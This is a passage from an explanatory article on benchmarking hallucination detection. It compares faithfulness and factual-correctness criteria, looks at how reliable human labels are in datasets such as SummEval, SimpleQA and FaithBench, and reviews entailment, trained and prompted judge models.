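| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each had 36 summaries with Unwanted content. If all three labels count, Claude has 62 hallucinated summaries and Llama has 51. On these counts, a user who objects only to Unwanted content has no reason to prefer either model, but one who wants nothing beyond the source would choose Llama. Tamber and colleagues ranked the same ten models by human labels and also found that the order depends on which labels count. Even a perfect judge model would not solve this problem, because these labels came from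 people.

With only 75 summaries per model, a difference of a few percentage points between models means little. The rates are also far higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose difficult passages.

The hallucination rate also depends on how annotators' labels are combined. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported, instead of the most severe label from any annotator. This reduced the number of Unwanted summaries from 424 to 396 and increased the number of clean ones from 175 to 203. The same FaithBench summaries and annotations therefore give an overall hallucination rate of 52.8% if one uses majorities and counts only Unwanted content, and 76.7% if one uses the most severe label from any annotator and counts everything.

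### Faithfulness and factual correctness as formal criteria

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, reduce much of this dispute to two rules. They study question answering, where a judge compares the model's answer with a short reference answer from the benchmark, such as "Paris". If R is the reference and c is a claim in the model's answer, R ⊨ c means the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means the reference contradicts it.

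- Faithfulness: the answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Factual correctness: the answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

The faithfulness and factual correctness rules both apply to the whole answer, so one bad claim makes the answer a hallucination. If the question is the capital of France, "Lyon" fails under both rules, and so does "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. The rules differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. If the question is the color of a clear sky and the reference is "blue", then "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is hallucinated under faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

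With the bridge passage as the reference, the six example sentences would probably come out like this:

| Sentence | FaithBench label | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1934. | Unwanted | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The bridge is in Australia. | Benign | Hallucinated | Passes |
| The bridge is in New Zealand. | Unwanted | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Benign or Questionable | Hallucinated, unless the judge accepts the inference | Passes |
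| A record crowd came to the ceremony. | Unwanted or Questionable | Hallucinated | Depends on whether it is false |
| Here is a short summary. | None | Passes | Passes |

The original four-sentence summary fails both criteria because it gives the wrong year. Without the sentence containing that error, it still fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness, because Australia is the right country and the crowd's surprise isn't the kind of specific detail, such as a date, name or number, that factual correctness covers.

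Factual correctness in this sense is not quite the same as factuality, because the second criterion allows true additions to the reference but not corrections of its errors. If the passage misprinted the opening year as 1923 and a model wrote the correct year, 1932, from memory, the answer would count as a hallucination under both rules.

### Seven judges under both criteria

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of criterion changes the labels. They drew 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, producing 900 answers.

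One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. They started from the reference answer and consulted Wikipedia or the web when it wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). The main annotator found hallucinations in 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's.

Seven judge models then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference does not support or that it contradicts, and it forbade outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt stated that a detail's absence from the reference is not a contradiction and that correct extra details are fine. It also took the judge through a short series of yes-or-no questions. For Gemma's 300 answers, the results were:

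| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt | Hallucination rate, faithfulness prompt | Hallucination rate, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.240 | 0.766 | 79.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.498 | 0.770 | 57.3% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.592 | 0.686 | 46.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.740 | 0.764 | 44.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.463 | 0.623 | 56.3% | 29.7% |
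| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.376 | 0.607 | 66.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.227 | 0.470 | 59.0% | 22.3% |

Kappa here measures agreement with the human labels, which gave a hallucination rate of 38.0%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing the judge's prompt cut Gemma's hallucination rate by more than half, even though Gemma's answers were the same. The effect was even larger on Mistral's answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.021.

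GPT-5.4 arguably did as instructed, so its false alarms don't show that it is a poor judge. The prompt told it to flag anything that the reference doesn't support, and a one-word reference supports very little. Valjakka and colleagues note that these false alarms are errors only with respect to factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's rate hardly changed between the prompts on any of the three sets of answers. It seems to have accepted true additions even when the prompt didn't allow them, though the researchers did not establish why. The two leading models thus gave very different rates under one prompt and nearly the same rate under the other.

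Llama-3-8B was the main exception to the general improvement. The second prompt made it too permissive, and its agreement with people fell on two of the three sets of answers. It missed 117 of 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. Like the other six judges, it had passed a check with six simple cases, so it could apply the rule to easy examples but not reliably to real answers.

The second prompt was also longer and more structured than the first, which might have explained the gains. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each criterion. Over all 900 answers, kappa for faithfulness was 0.41 with the short prompt and 0.31 with the structured one, while kappa for factual correctness was 0.71 with the short prompt and 0.74 with the structured one. Most of the gain therefore came from the change in criterion, which took little more than one added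 sentence allowing information absent from the reference if it is true.

To test directly whether true additions were causing the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to cut 140 answers that both annotators had passed down to the core answer. The model could remove words but not add, change or reorder them. People checked the results and rejected two. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. One original answer, for example, stated that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, while the reference was just "Melbourne".

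GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the 138 full answers, a false alarm rate of 52.9%. It flagged 32 of the shortened ones, or 23.2%. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went from passed to flagged. Additions therefore caused more than half of the false alarms on the full answers, but not all, since 28 answers stayed flagged after the cuts.

The study used only English questions with short reference answers, and only small models answered them. Its main results rely on one annotator's labels. More than a quarter of the answers (258) were cut off by a length limit, and judges agreed with the annotator less often on long answers than on short ones. No one labeled the answers by the faithfulness criterion, so the study can't show which judge applied it best.

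The size of the effect also doesn't apply to summaries, because a one-word reference leaves almost everything unsupported, while a whole article supports most of what a decent summary contains. In FaithBench, a Benign addition was the worst fault in only about one summary in ten. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summarization and for answers from retrieved documents, but they object to benchmarks that are meant to measure factual correctness but use a faithfulness judge.

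### Whether true additions should count

The argument for strict scoring is strongest when the reader needs to know what a particular document contains. Suppose the bridge passage were a witness statement and a lawyer read only the summary. The sentence about the crowd's surprise would attribute to the witness something they never said, which would mislead the lawyer even if everyone there had been surprised.

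The same applies to medical records. If a model writes "no known allergies" in a patient's notes because most patients have none, the sentence will usually be true, and it is dangerous if nobody asked. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which deals with AI-written clinical notes, warns that recent models tend to produce plausible but unverifiable content instead of outright fabrications, and that clinical plausibility is not factual accuracy. (Its title calls for a less literal definition of hallucination, so the warning doesn't come from advocates of strict scoring.)

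Strict scoring is also easier to audit, because anyone can repeat the check using only the document and the summary. Under a tolerant rule, someone has to establish that each addition is true. Bao and colleagues found that models often padded their summaries of short passages with information that was hard to validate even with outside knowledge. If a judge model checks such additions from memory, its own factual errors affect the hallucination rate.

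The best evidence for tolerating unsupported additions comes from human writers. Maynez and colleagues had annotators apply the strict standard to one-sentence summaries by BBC journalists, and 76.9% contained something that the article didn't support, compared with 73.1% for the best model. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true. The journalists' figure is partly an artifact, because their sentences were introductions to the articles and often contained facts that the text below didn't repeat. But some of the additions were harmless background, of the kind that turns "Barack Obama" into "President Obama". Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are factual and make summaries better.

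Some readers need a summary to add information that isn't in the source. *PlainQAFact* (2025) is about summaries that explain medical research to the public, which need definitions, background and examples that the original abstract leaves out. A summary that never explains "hypertension" may be faithful to the abstract but useless to a patient. *PlainQAFact* checks most of such a summary against the abstract but looks up outside evidence for the added explanations, so it can accept a correct definition and still catch a wrong one. Strict scoring discourages such additions, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying parts of the article.

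The strict rule seems right for leaderboards like Vectara's, where the prompt forbids outside knowledge and now also inference. A model that adds the word "Australia" has broken an instruction, whether or not the addition is correct. But a rate that includes such additions measures how well a model keeps to its source, so presenting it as the share of summaries that contain falsehoods is misleading. Strict scoring is much harder to defend for short-answer questions about the world, since the reference was never meant to contain every true detail one could add. Testers who label additions separately, as FaithBench does, can publish both figures, such as 48.0% and 82.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are more informative together than either is alone.

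## How reliable the human labels are

Mistakes in the human labels distort a judge model's measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain something unsupported, but the annotators notice only 15 of them. If a perfect judge flags all 20, five are counted as false alarms and its measured precision is 75%, while a worse judge that misses the same five summaries as the annotators gets a perfect score.

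### From ratings to yes or no

Human labels are often converted to a yes or a no from some other form. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 11 older datasets on which researchers test judges. The original annotators had used different scales, and some had labeled sentences while others labeled whole texts. *TRUE* converts these into one label per text, either consistent or inconsistent with the source.

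SummEval, one of the datasets, has 1,600 news summaries that three experts rated for consistency from 1 to 5. TRUE counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, which has 235 news summaries, three annotators accepted or rejected each sentence, and a summary is consistent if each sentence was accepted by at least two of them. For the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, each annotator judged the whole summary, and the majority verdict is the label.

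The same opinions can come out differently under these rules. Take the bridge summary without the wrong year, and suppose that one annotator objects to the sentence about Australia and another to the crowd's surprise:

| Sentence | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge joined the two shores of the harbour. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge is in Australia. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
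| The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The summary is consistent under the QAGS-C rule because a majority of annotators accepted each sentence. A majority vote on the whole summary would make it inconsistent, because two of the three annotators found something unsupported. It is also inconsistent under the SummEval rule, which requires only one objection.

After conversion, 18.4% of the SummEval summaries and 51.9% of the QAGS-C summaries are inconsistent. The conversion rules on their own should produce the opposite gap, because unanimity is harder to reach than a majority. The articles are also similar in length, at 359 and 383 words on average. A likelier cause is that different systems wrote the summaries. Some of SummEval's systems only select sentences from the article, so their summaries are less likely to contain invented content. The QAGS-C annotators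 also saw one sentence at a time, which may have helped them catch errors that they would have missed when reading the whole summary.

The labels also depend on whose ratings the rule uses. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had five crowd workers rate every summary in addition to the experts, but TRUE leaves out the crowd workers' ratings. One of the articles is about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. According to one summary, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave that summary an average of 2.0 for consistency. Another summary is clumsy ("caught on camera camera camera"), but the experts gave it 5.0. The crowd workers gave the first 3.4 and the second 3.2. They seem to have marked the second one down for its style, although style had a separate rating.

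*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement for both groups as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators. The experts reached 0.798 on consistency. The crowd workers reached only 0.48 to 0.51 across the four qualities they rated, and agreement between the two groups was never above 0.247. Leaving out the crowd workers' ratings therefore seems right, but many datasets have no expert ratings.

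### Whether annotators check every sentence

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators who give one label to a whole summary accept it if most of it is right, even when one sentence is unsupported.

Suppose a summary has three sentences and the source doesn't support the second. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones score 0, the scores are 1, 0 and 1. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary fails. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may well pass the summary.

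The researchers tested whether human labels are closer to the minimum or the mean of a summary's sentence labels. They took four benchmarks with one human label per summary, had five open models label every sentence, and correlated each summary's minimum and mean with its human label. If the judge were perfect and the annotators strict, the minimum would always equal the human label, and the mean would fit less well. A mean that fits as well or better therefore suggests that the annotators are not labeling strictly.

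However, judges make mistakes, and these affect the minimum more than the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a flawless three-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.67. An inaccurate judge could therefore make strict annotators look lenient. Zhang and colleagues calculated what sentence-level error rates the test can tolerate: up to 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN, up to 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% on DiverSumm and HaluEval. They checked five judges against hand labels for the sentences of 100 summaries, and all five stayed under these limits. But the calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, which is often untrue of real judges.

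The researchers also looked at "suspicious" summaries, which people had labeled faithful although all five judges flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed up to 25 of these per benchmark and decided whether each sentence that all five judges had flagged was really unsupported. The correlations in this table are for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge:

| Benchmark | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Judges for which the mean fits better | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed |
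|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean fits better than the minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks, but for only three of the five on the other two. HaluEval, with 20,000 examples, is the only benchmark large enough for the confidence intervals of the minimum and the mean not to overlap. The small gaps elsewhere don't rule out averaging by the annotators, because the test has little power when few summaries mix good and bad sentences. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

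HaluEval's summaries include reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which sometimes contain leftover website text. Fabbri and colleagues show one that ends by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news. If a benchmark labels such a summary faithful because it came with the article, the label is wrong, and the error doesn't come from averaging annotators' judgments.

AggreFact-Other is even weaker evidence. The researchers sampled sentences from it to check the judges, but 54% were fragments or too unclear to label, which left 28. The researchers also did all the annotation themselves. When they reviewed suspicious summaries, they had to label only the sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they knew the judges' decisions.

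The labeling errors are harder to dispute than the explanation for them. If the confirmed share of errors held for all of HaluEval's suspicious summaries, roughly one in eight of its "faithful" summaries would contain an unsupported sentence. A judge that correctly flagged them all would have lower measured accuracy and rank below a more lenient judge.

### Second opinions on old labels

Honovich and colleagues checked some of the human labels in their own collection. The label was wrong in 35 of 80 examples where their three best automatic methods all disagreed with it, and in 27 of 100 examples where one or two of them did. In a random sample of 100, they found 10 wrong labels, and they concluded that the high error rates were peculiar to hard examples. This is only partly reassuring, because a perfect judge would still score about 90% with 10% of labels wrong, and the hard examples, where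 more labels are wrong, are the ones that separate good judges from each other.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, searched four of the TRUE datasets more systematically for wrong labels, using 160 examples from each. Four language models relabeled the examples under four prompts. Where the models' combined verdict contradicted the original label, two of the researchers decided the case without seeing either one. They found wrong labels in 6.2% of the examples from the best dataset and 21.2% from the worst. They sided with the models in about 46% of all disagreements, and in more than two thirds of those where the models were more than 95% confident.

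Atasoy and colleagues did something similar with newer models and got a result much more favourable to the models. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash label all the summaries in QAGS-C and SummEval. The two models and the dataset label did not all agree in 41 cases in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers re-examined all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. When both models disagreed with the dataset label, the researchers sided with the models in 71.4% of cases on QAGS-C (15 of 21) and 87.3% on SummEval (55 of 63).

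The procedure somewhat favored the models. The two adjudicators saw the original label, each model's explanation, and the words it flagged. They used their own definitions of hallucination, and neither had experience in the field. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, it was settled by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models.

Their decisions were also lopsided. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, show how often the adjudicators agreed with whichever model or models had contradicted the dataset label:

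| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a summary that the dataset has as consistent | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Model passed a summary that the dataset has as hallucinated | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

In total the adjudicators accepted 92% of the flags but only 44% of the passes. The models' flags may really have been that accurate, or the explanations may have swayed the adjudicators. A flag came with a quoted phrase and a reason to distrust it, while a pass gave them nothing specific to look at, and most phrases look a little suspicious once someone has questioned them. Showing the same cases to other people without the explanations could distinguish these possibilities. The blind procedure that Nahum and colleagues used comes closest, and its 46% is far lower than 92%, but it involved different datasets and models, so the comparison can't show which possibility is right.

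With the new labels, Gemini's measured accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%, so Gemini's lead grew from under two points to six. The SummEval gains are less certain, because Atasoy and colleagues assumed that the 142 conflicts nobody re-examined would have turned out like the first 100.

The share of hallucinated summaries also rose, from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval. The SummEval increase appears to include only the changes among the 100 re-examined summaries. If the other 142 followed the same pattern, the SummEval share would be about 23.5%.

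Neither project rechecked examples where the models agreed with the original label. Errors shared by people and models therefore stay in the data, and corrections can only move labels toward the models' answers. This method by itself produces some rise in the models' measured accuracy. A random sample like the one from Honovich and colleagues avoids this, but finding the same number of errors takes much more work.

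### Wrong answers in SimpleQA

The human labels in closed-book benchmarks are reference answers. If a reference is wrong, the benchmark counts a correct answer as a hallucination.

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. As a final check a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers went through all 56:

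| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader was mistaken | 15 |
| The third person gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third person contradicted their own source | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real problem | 28 |

Wei and colleagues therefore put the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Few of the problems were simple mistakes. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities, which could mean by road or by air. Sometimes reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers, such as the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition (it was there in both 2014 and 2015).

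Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google produced *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they cut were not wrong. They removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose sources restricted use by AI companies, and questions from overrepresented topics. These removals left 1,218 questions before the final cuts.

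They then compared the reference answers with the original sources and with the answers of models that could search the web. They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and another 44 whose numerical answers the sources did not support to within 5%. Where they could, they corrected an answer instead of removing the question.

Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 11.9%. That is about four times OpenAI's estimate, but it is not an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole, because in earlier steps they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong. This kept the test difficult, but it also raised the share of questions with bad reference answers, since a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

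They also replaced exact numbers with ranges where an approximate answer should be enough. The original reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282, and a model that answered 8,333 got no credit. The new range, 8,199 to 8,365, includes that answer. Removing the doubtful questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and adding the ranges raised it to 58.4%, with no change to the model itself. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered the score to 55.6%.

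### Error or ambiguity

When two people label the same text differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or the text may support both readings. The benchmark's maintainers should correct a mistake. If the text is ambiguous, the tester should report that, because a single label would hide it.

FaithBench has evidence of both. Its annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was as low as zero in some cases. Then they discussed their differences, with encouragement to hold their ground if they were confident. These are the alphas for three ways of grouping the four labels:

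| Categories | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, Unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, Benign, Unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or Benign, Questionable, Unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues report that discussion raised agreement significantly, which suggests that many of the first disagreements were oversights. The borderline labels lowered agreement again, which suggests that some disagreements came from real ambiguity. Because people can also persuade each other during discussion, the figure of 0.749 does not measure agreement between independent annotators. The kappa of 0.81 from Valjakka and colleagues comes from two people who worked separately on short answers.

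Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to count labeling errors and ambiguities separately. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, after discarding many statements that nobody could check (such as "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" meant). Four language models then labeled the examples. Two of the researchers examined each case where at least one model contradicted the human label and its reasoning passed three further checks. They judged 117 of these 344 examples mislabeled and 159 ambiguous, and found the model wrong in the other 68. The mislabeled examples made up 6.7% of the whole collection and the ambiguous ones 9.1%.

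In one of the ambiguous examples, the statement and the article use different names for Manchester United, "Red Devils" and "United". An annotator who doesn't follow English football would reasonably call the statement unsupported. Other examples are ambiguous because of vague wording, missing context or rounding. Even a careful annotator couldn't determine one right label in such cases unless the guidelines specified how much a reader should know or how much rounding to allow.

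After Seo and colleagues corrected the labeling errors and removed the ambiguous examples, the trained detector MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine judges, although its F1-macro rose from 73.4% to 81.2%. OpenAI's o1 rose from third place to second, and its F1-macro from 72.7% to 85.4%. Part of this shift may come from how the examples were selected. An example could be relabeled or removed only if a general-purpose language model had disagreed with its label, and such disagreements probably resemble o1's more than MiniCheck's. The researchers excluded the four models used for this selection from the ranking, but two of them also came from OpenAI.

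Correcting clear errors and scoring ambiguous examples separately seems better than forcing a label on every example. In a collection like this one, even with every error corrected, a judge that got all the clear examples right could have an accuracy from 90.9% to 100%, depending on how many of its answers to the ambiguous ones matched the labels. Two judges whose accuracy differs by a few points on such data may be equally good at finding hallucinations and differ only in how much inference they allow.

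## How judge models decide and how often they agree with people

How often a judge model agrees with human labels depends a good deal on how it works and whether it checks a whole summary at once or one claim at a time.

### Entailment-based detectors

An entailment model used to detect hallucinations takes the source as the premise and the output being checked as the hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, and a probability below a set threshold counts as a hallucination.

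According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues introduced the method for summaries in 2019 and found that models trained on the standard entailment datasets transferred poorly. Later researchers trained their models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

SummaC compares single sentences, so it can give a correct claim a low score when the evidence is spread over several sentences. Suppose a summary of the Sydney Harbour Bridge passage contains "Police led away the man who had slashed the ribbon". One sentence of the passage describes the slashing, and the next describes the police leading de Groot away. Neither implies the whole claim, so even the best match may score low.

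AlignScore compares text with larger chunks of the source, so it can consider two source sentences that together support a claim. But evidence from opposite ends of a long document can still fall into different chunks. AlignScore's training was also much broader, covering 4.7 million examples from seven tasks.

Valjakka and colleagues point out that entailment scores cannot distinguish a true addition from a false one, because they measure only whether the premise supports a statement. If the premise doesn't say where a bridge is, "The bridge is in Australia" and "The bridge is in New Zealand" should both score low. Entailment scoring is therefore unsuitable for checking factual correctness against a short reference answer.

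### Trained detectors

HHEM and MiniCheck take the same input as an entailment model and also return a number, but their developers trained them on examples of supported and unsupported text. HHEM-2.1-Open is very small, with 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), about a sixtieth as many as the largest version of MiniCheck. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but Tamber and colleagues disclose that the data included part of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations.

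Human labels are too expensive to collect at the scale training needs, so MiniCheck's developers had large language models write examples. GPT-4 wrote them for the original version, and Llama-3.1-405B wrote 35,000 for the largest one. One way to make an unsupported example is to remove evidence. The bridge passage supports the claim that police led away the man who had slashed the ribbon. If the sentence about the sword is deleted, the passage no longer supports that claim, so nobody has to label the new pair by hand.

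A more elaborate recipe comes from Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, who trained a detector of the same name that also explains its verdicts:

1. They had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, judge claims from public datasets and explain each verdict.
2. They discarded examples where the verdict contradicted the dataset's label or the explanation didn't make the right label more likely for a small model. They also dropped examples that didn't help with a varied set of other cases.
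3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the examples that were left.
4. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

The filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1-macro over 12 test sets was 56.3% before training and 86.4% afterwards. Ordinary training on all 52,000 examples reached 79.1%, so the quality of artificial data seems to matter more than the quantity.

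A detector trained on artificial data may learn to recognize the artificial errors rather than unsupported content. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small model, as a detector on several datasets and tested it on held-out examples from each. Its F1 was 99.6% on HaluEval, where a model had been instructed to write wrong answers, but only 67.1% on RAGTruth and 66.3% on their own TRIVIA+, where the errors had arisen naturally. A detector's score on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds natural ones.

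### Prompted judges that read the whole output

A prompted judge receives instructions, the source and the output to check, and it replies in text. The prompt from Atasoy and colleagues asks for a reason and the hallucinated words, but "only the first one you can find". For the four-sentence bridge summary, a good judge should return something like this:

| Field | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reason | The article gives 1932 as the year of the opening, but the summary gives 1934. |
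| Span | 1934 |

The summary therefore counts as hallucinated. The sentences about Australia and the crowd's surprise don't appear in the judge's reply. If someone corrected the year and ran the judge again, the verdict would depend on whether it flagged either sentence. Such a reply is enough for a rate that counts whole summaries, but it can't show how much of a summary is wrong.

Asking a judge to mark the exact words that are hallucinated makes its verdict easier to check but not easy to score, since one person may mark "1934" and another "It opened in 1934". *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) measured this disagreement with a dataset in which several people had marked the hallucinated words in the same answers. It scored each person's marks against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 28.8% when only identical stretches counted as matches and 65.3% when the score was based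 on overlapping characters. A judge that marked text exactly as a typical annotator does would therefore score poorly if only identical stretches counted.

Whole-summary verdicts avoid this problem. In the test by Atasoy and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini agreed with 88.7% of the original SummEval labels and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 86.9%, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 81.6%. The two models' similar accuracy on QAGS-C, where about half the summaries contain hallucinations, is much better evidence that they can detect hallucinations.

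Prompted judges also need to be fairly large. Tamber and colleagues gave the 2023 ChatGPT prompt to two sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model. Balanced accuracy, averaged over four datasets, was 65.7% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 75.3% for the one with 72 billion.

### Judges that first split the output into claims

FActScore and RAGAS both use a language model to split an output into claims. A judge then checks each claim against the source, and the score is the share of claims the source supports. FActScore was designed for long texts such as biographies, and RAGAS for answers based on retrieved documents.

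The bridge summary might produce this list:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge joined the two shores of the harbour. | Supported |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934. | Unsupported |
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge is in Australia. | Unsupported |
| There was an interruption at the opening. | Supported |
| There was a crowd at the opening. | Supported |
| The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Unsupported |

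Three of six claims pass, so the score is 50%. The last three claims all come from one sentence. If the splitting model had left that sentence whole, one of four claims would have passed and the score would have been 25%, although the summary and the judge's standard were the same.

Splitting a summary into claims makes a judge less likely to overlook one bad detail, but it also gives the judge more chances to flag a claim wrongly. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and a summary fails if any claim is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, a summary with ten supported claims fails about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

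When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the inputs for ten judges, no judge's average F1-macro changed by more than 0.5 points. But their test sets consist mostly of single claims or sentences, which leave little to split, so whole summaries are a better test of whether splitting helps.

### The comparison by Tamber and colleagues

Tamber and colleagues tested trained detectors and prompted judges on four sets of human-labeled summaries. AggreFact has summaries by systems older than ChatGPT. RAGTruth has summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models of the same period, TofuEval has summaries of meetings, and FaithBench has the difficult cases from Vectara's leaderboard. These are balanced accuracies for whole summaries:

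| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6%* | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
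| GPT-4o, 2023 prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5%* | 77.4% |

\* The FaithBench researchers used this judge to select the articles.

The prompted judges worked zero-shot, with no labeled examples in the prompt. The best average was below 78%, and no zero-shot judge exceeded 68.8% on FaithBench. HHEM-2.1-Open was barely better than chance on FaithBench, a result that is more believable because the team included many Vectara researchers. These results are for models from early 2025.

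The detectors that FaithBench used to select its articles will tend to do worse on them than on ordinary articles, because whenever those detectors disagreed, at least one was wrong. HHEM's 52.6% in the FaithBench column is therefore not an estimate of its accuracy on the whole leaderboard. The selection does not fully explain the low score, though, because AlignScore and MiniCheck also did badly and had no part in choosing the articles.

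Tamber and colleagues then had Llama-3.3-70B split the summaries into claims and repeated the test:

| Judge | FaithBench, whole | FaithBench, claims | Average, whole | Average, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 50.3% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 55.7% | 60.1% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 67.4% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
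| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 65.3% | 76.6% | 73.0% |

(The figures for o3-mini and GPT-4o use the FACTS prompt for whole summaries and the RAGAS prompt for claims, so splitting is not the only difference.)

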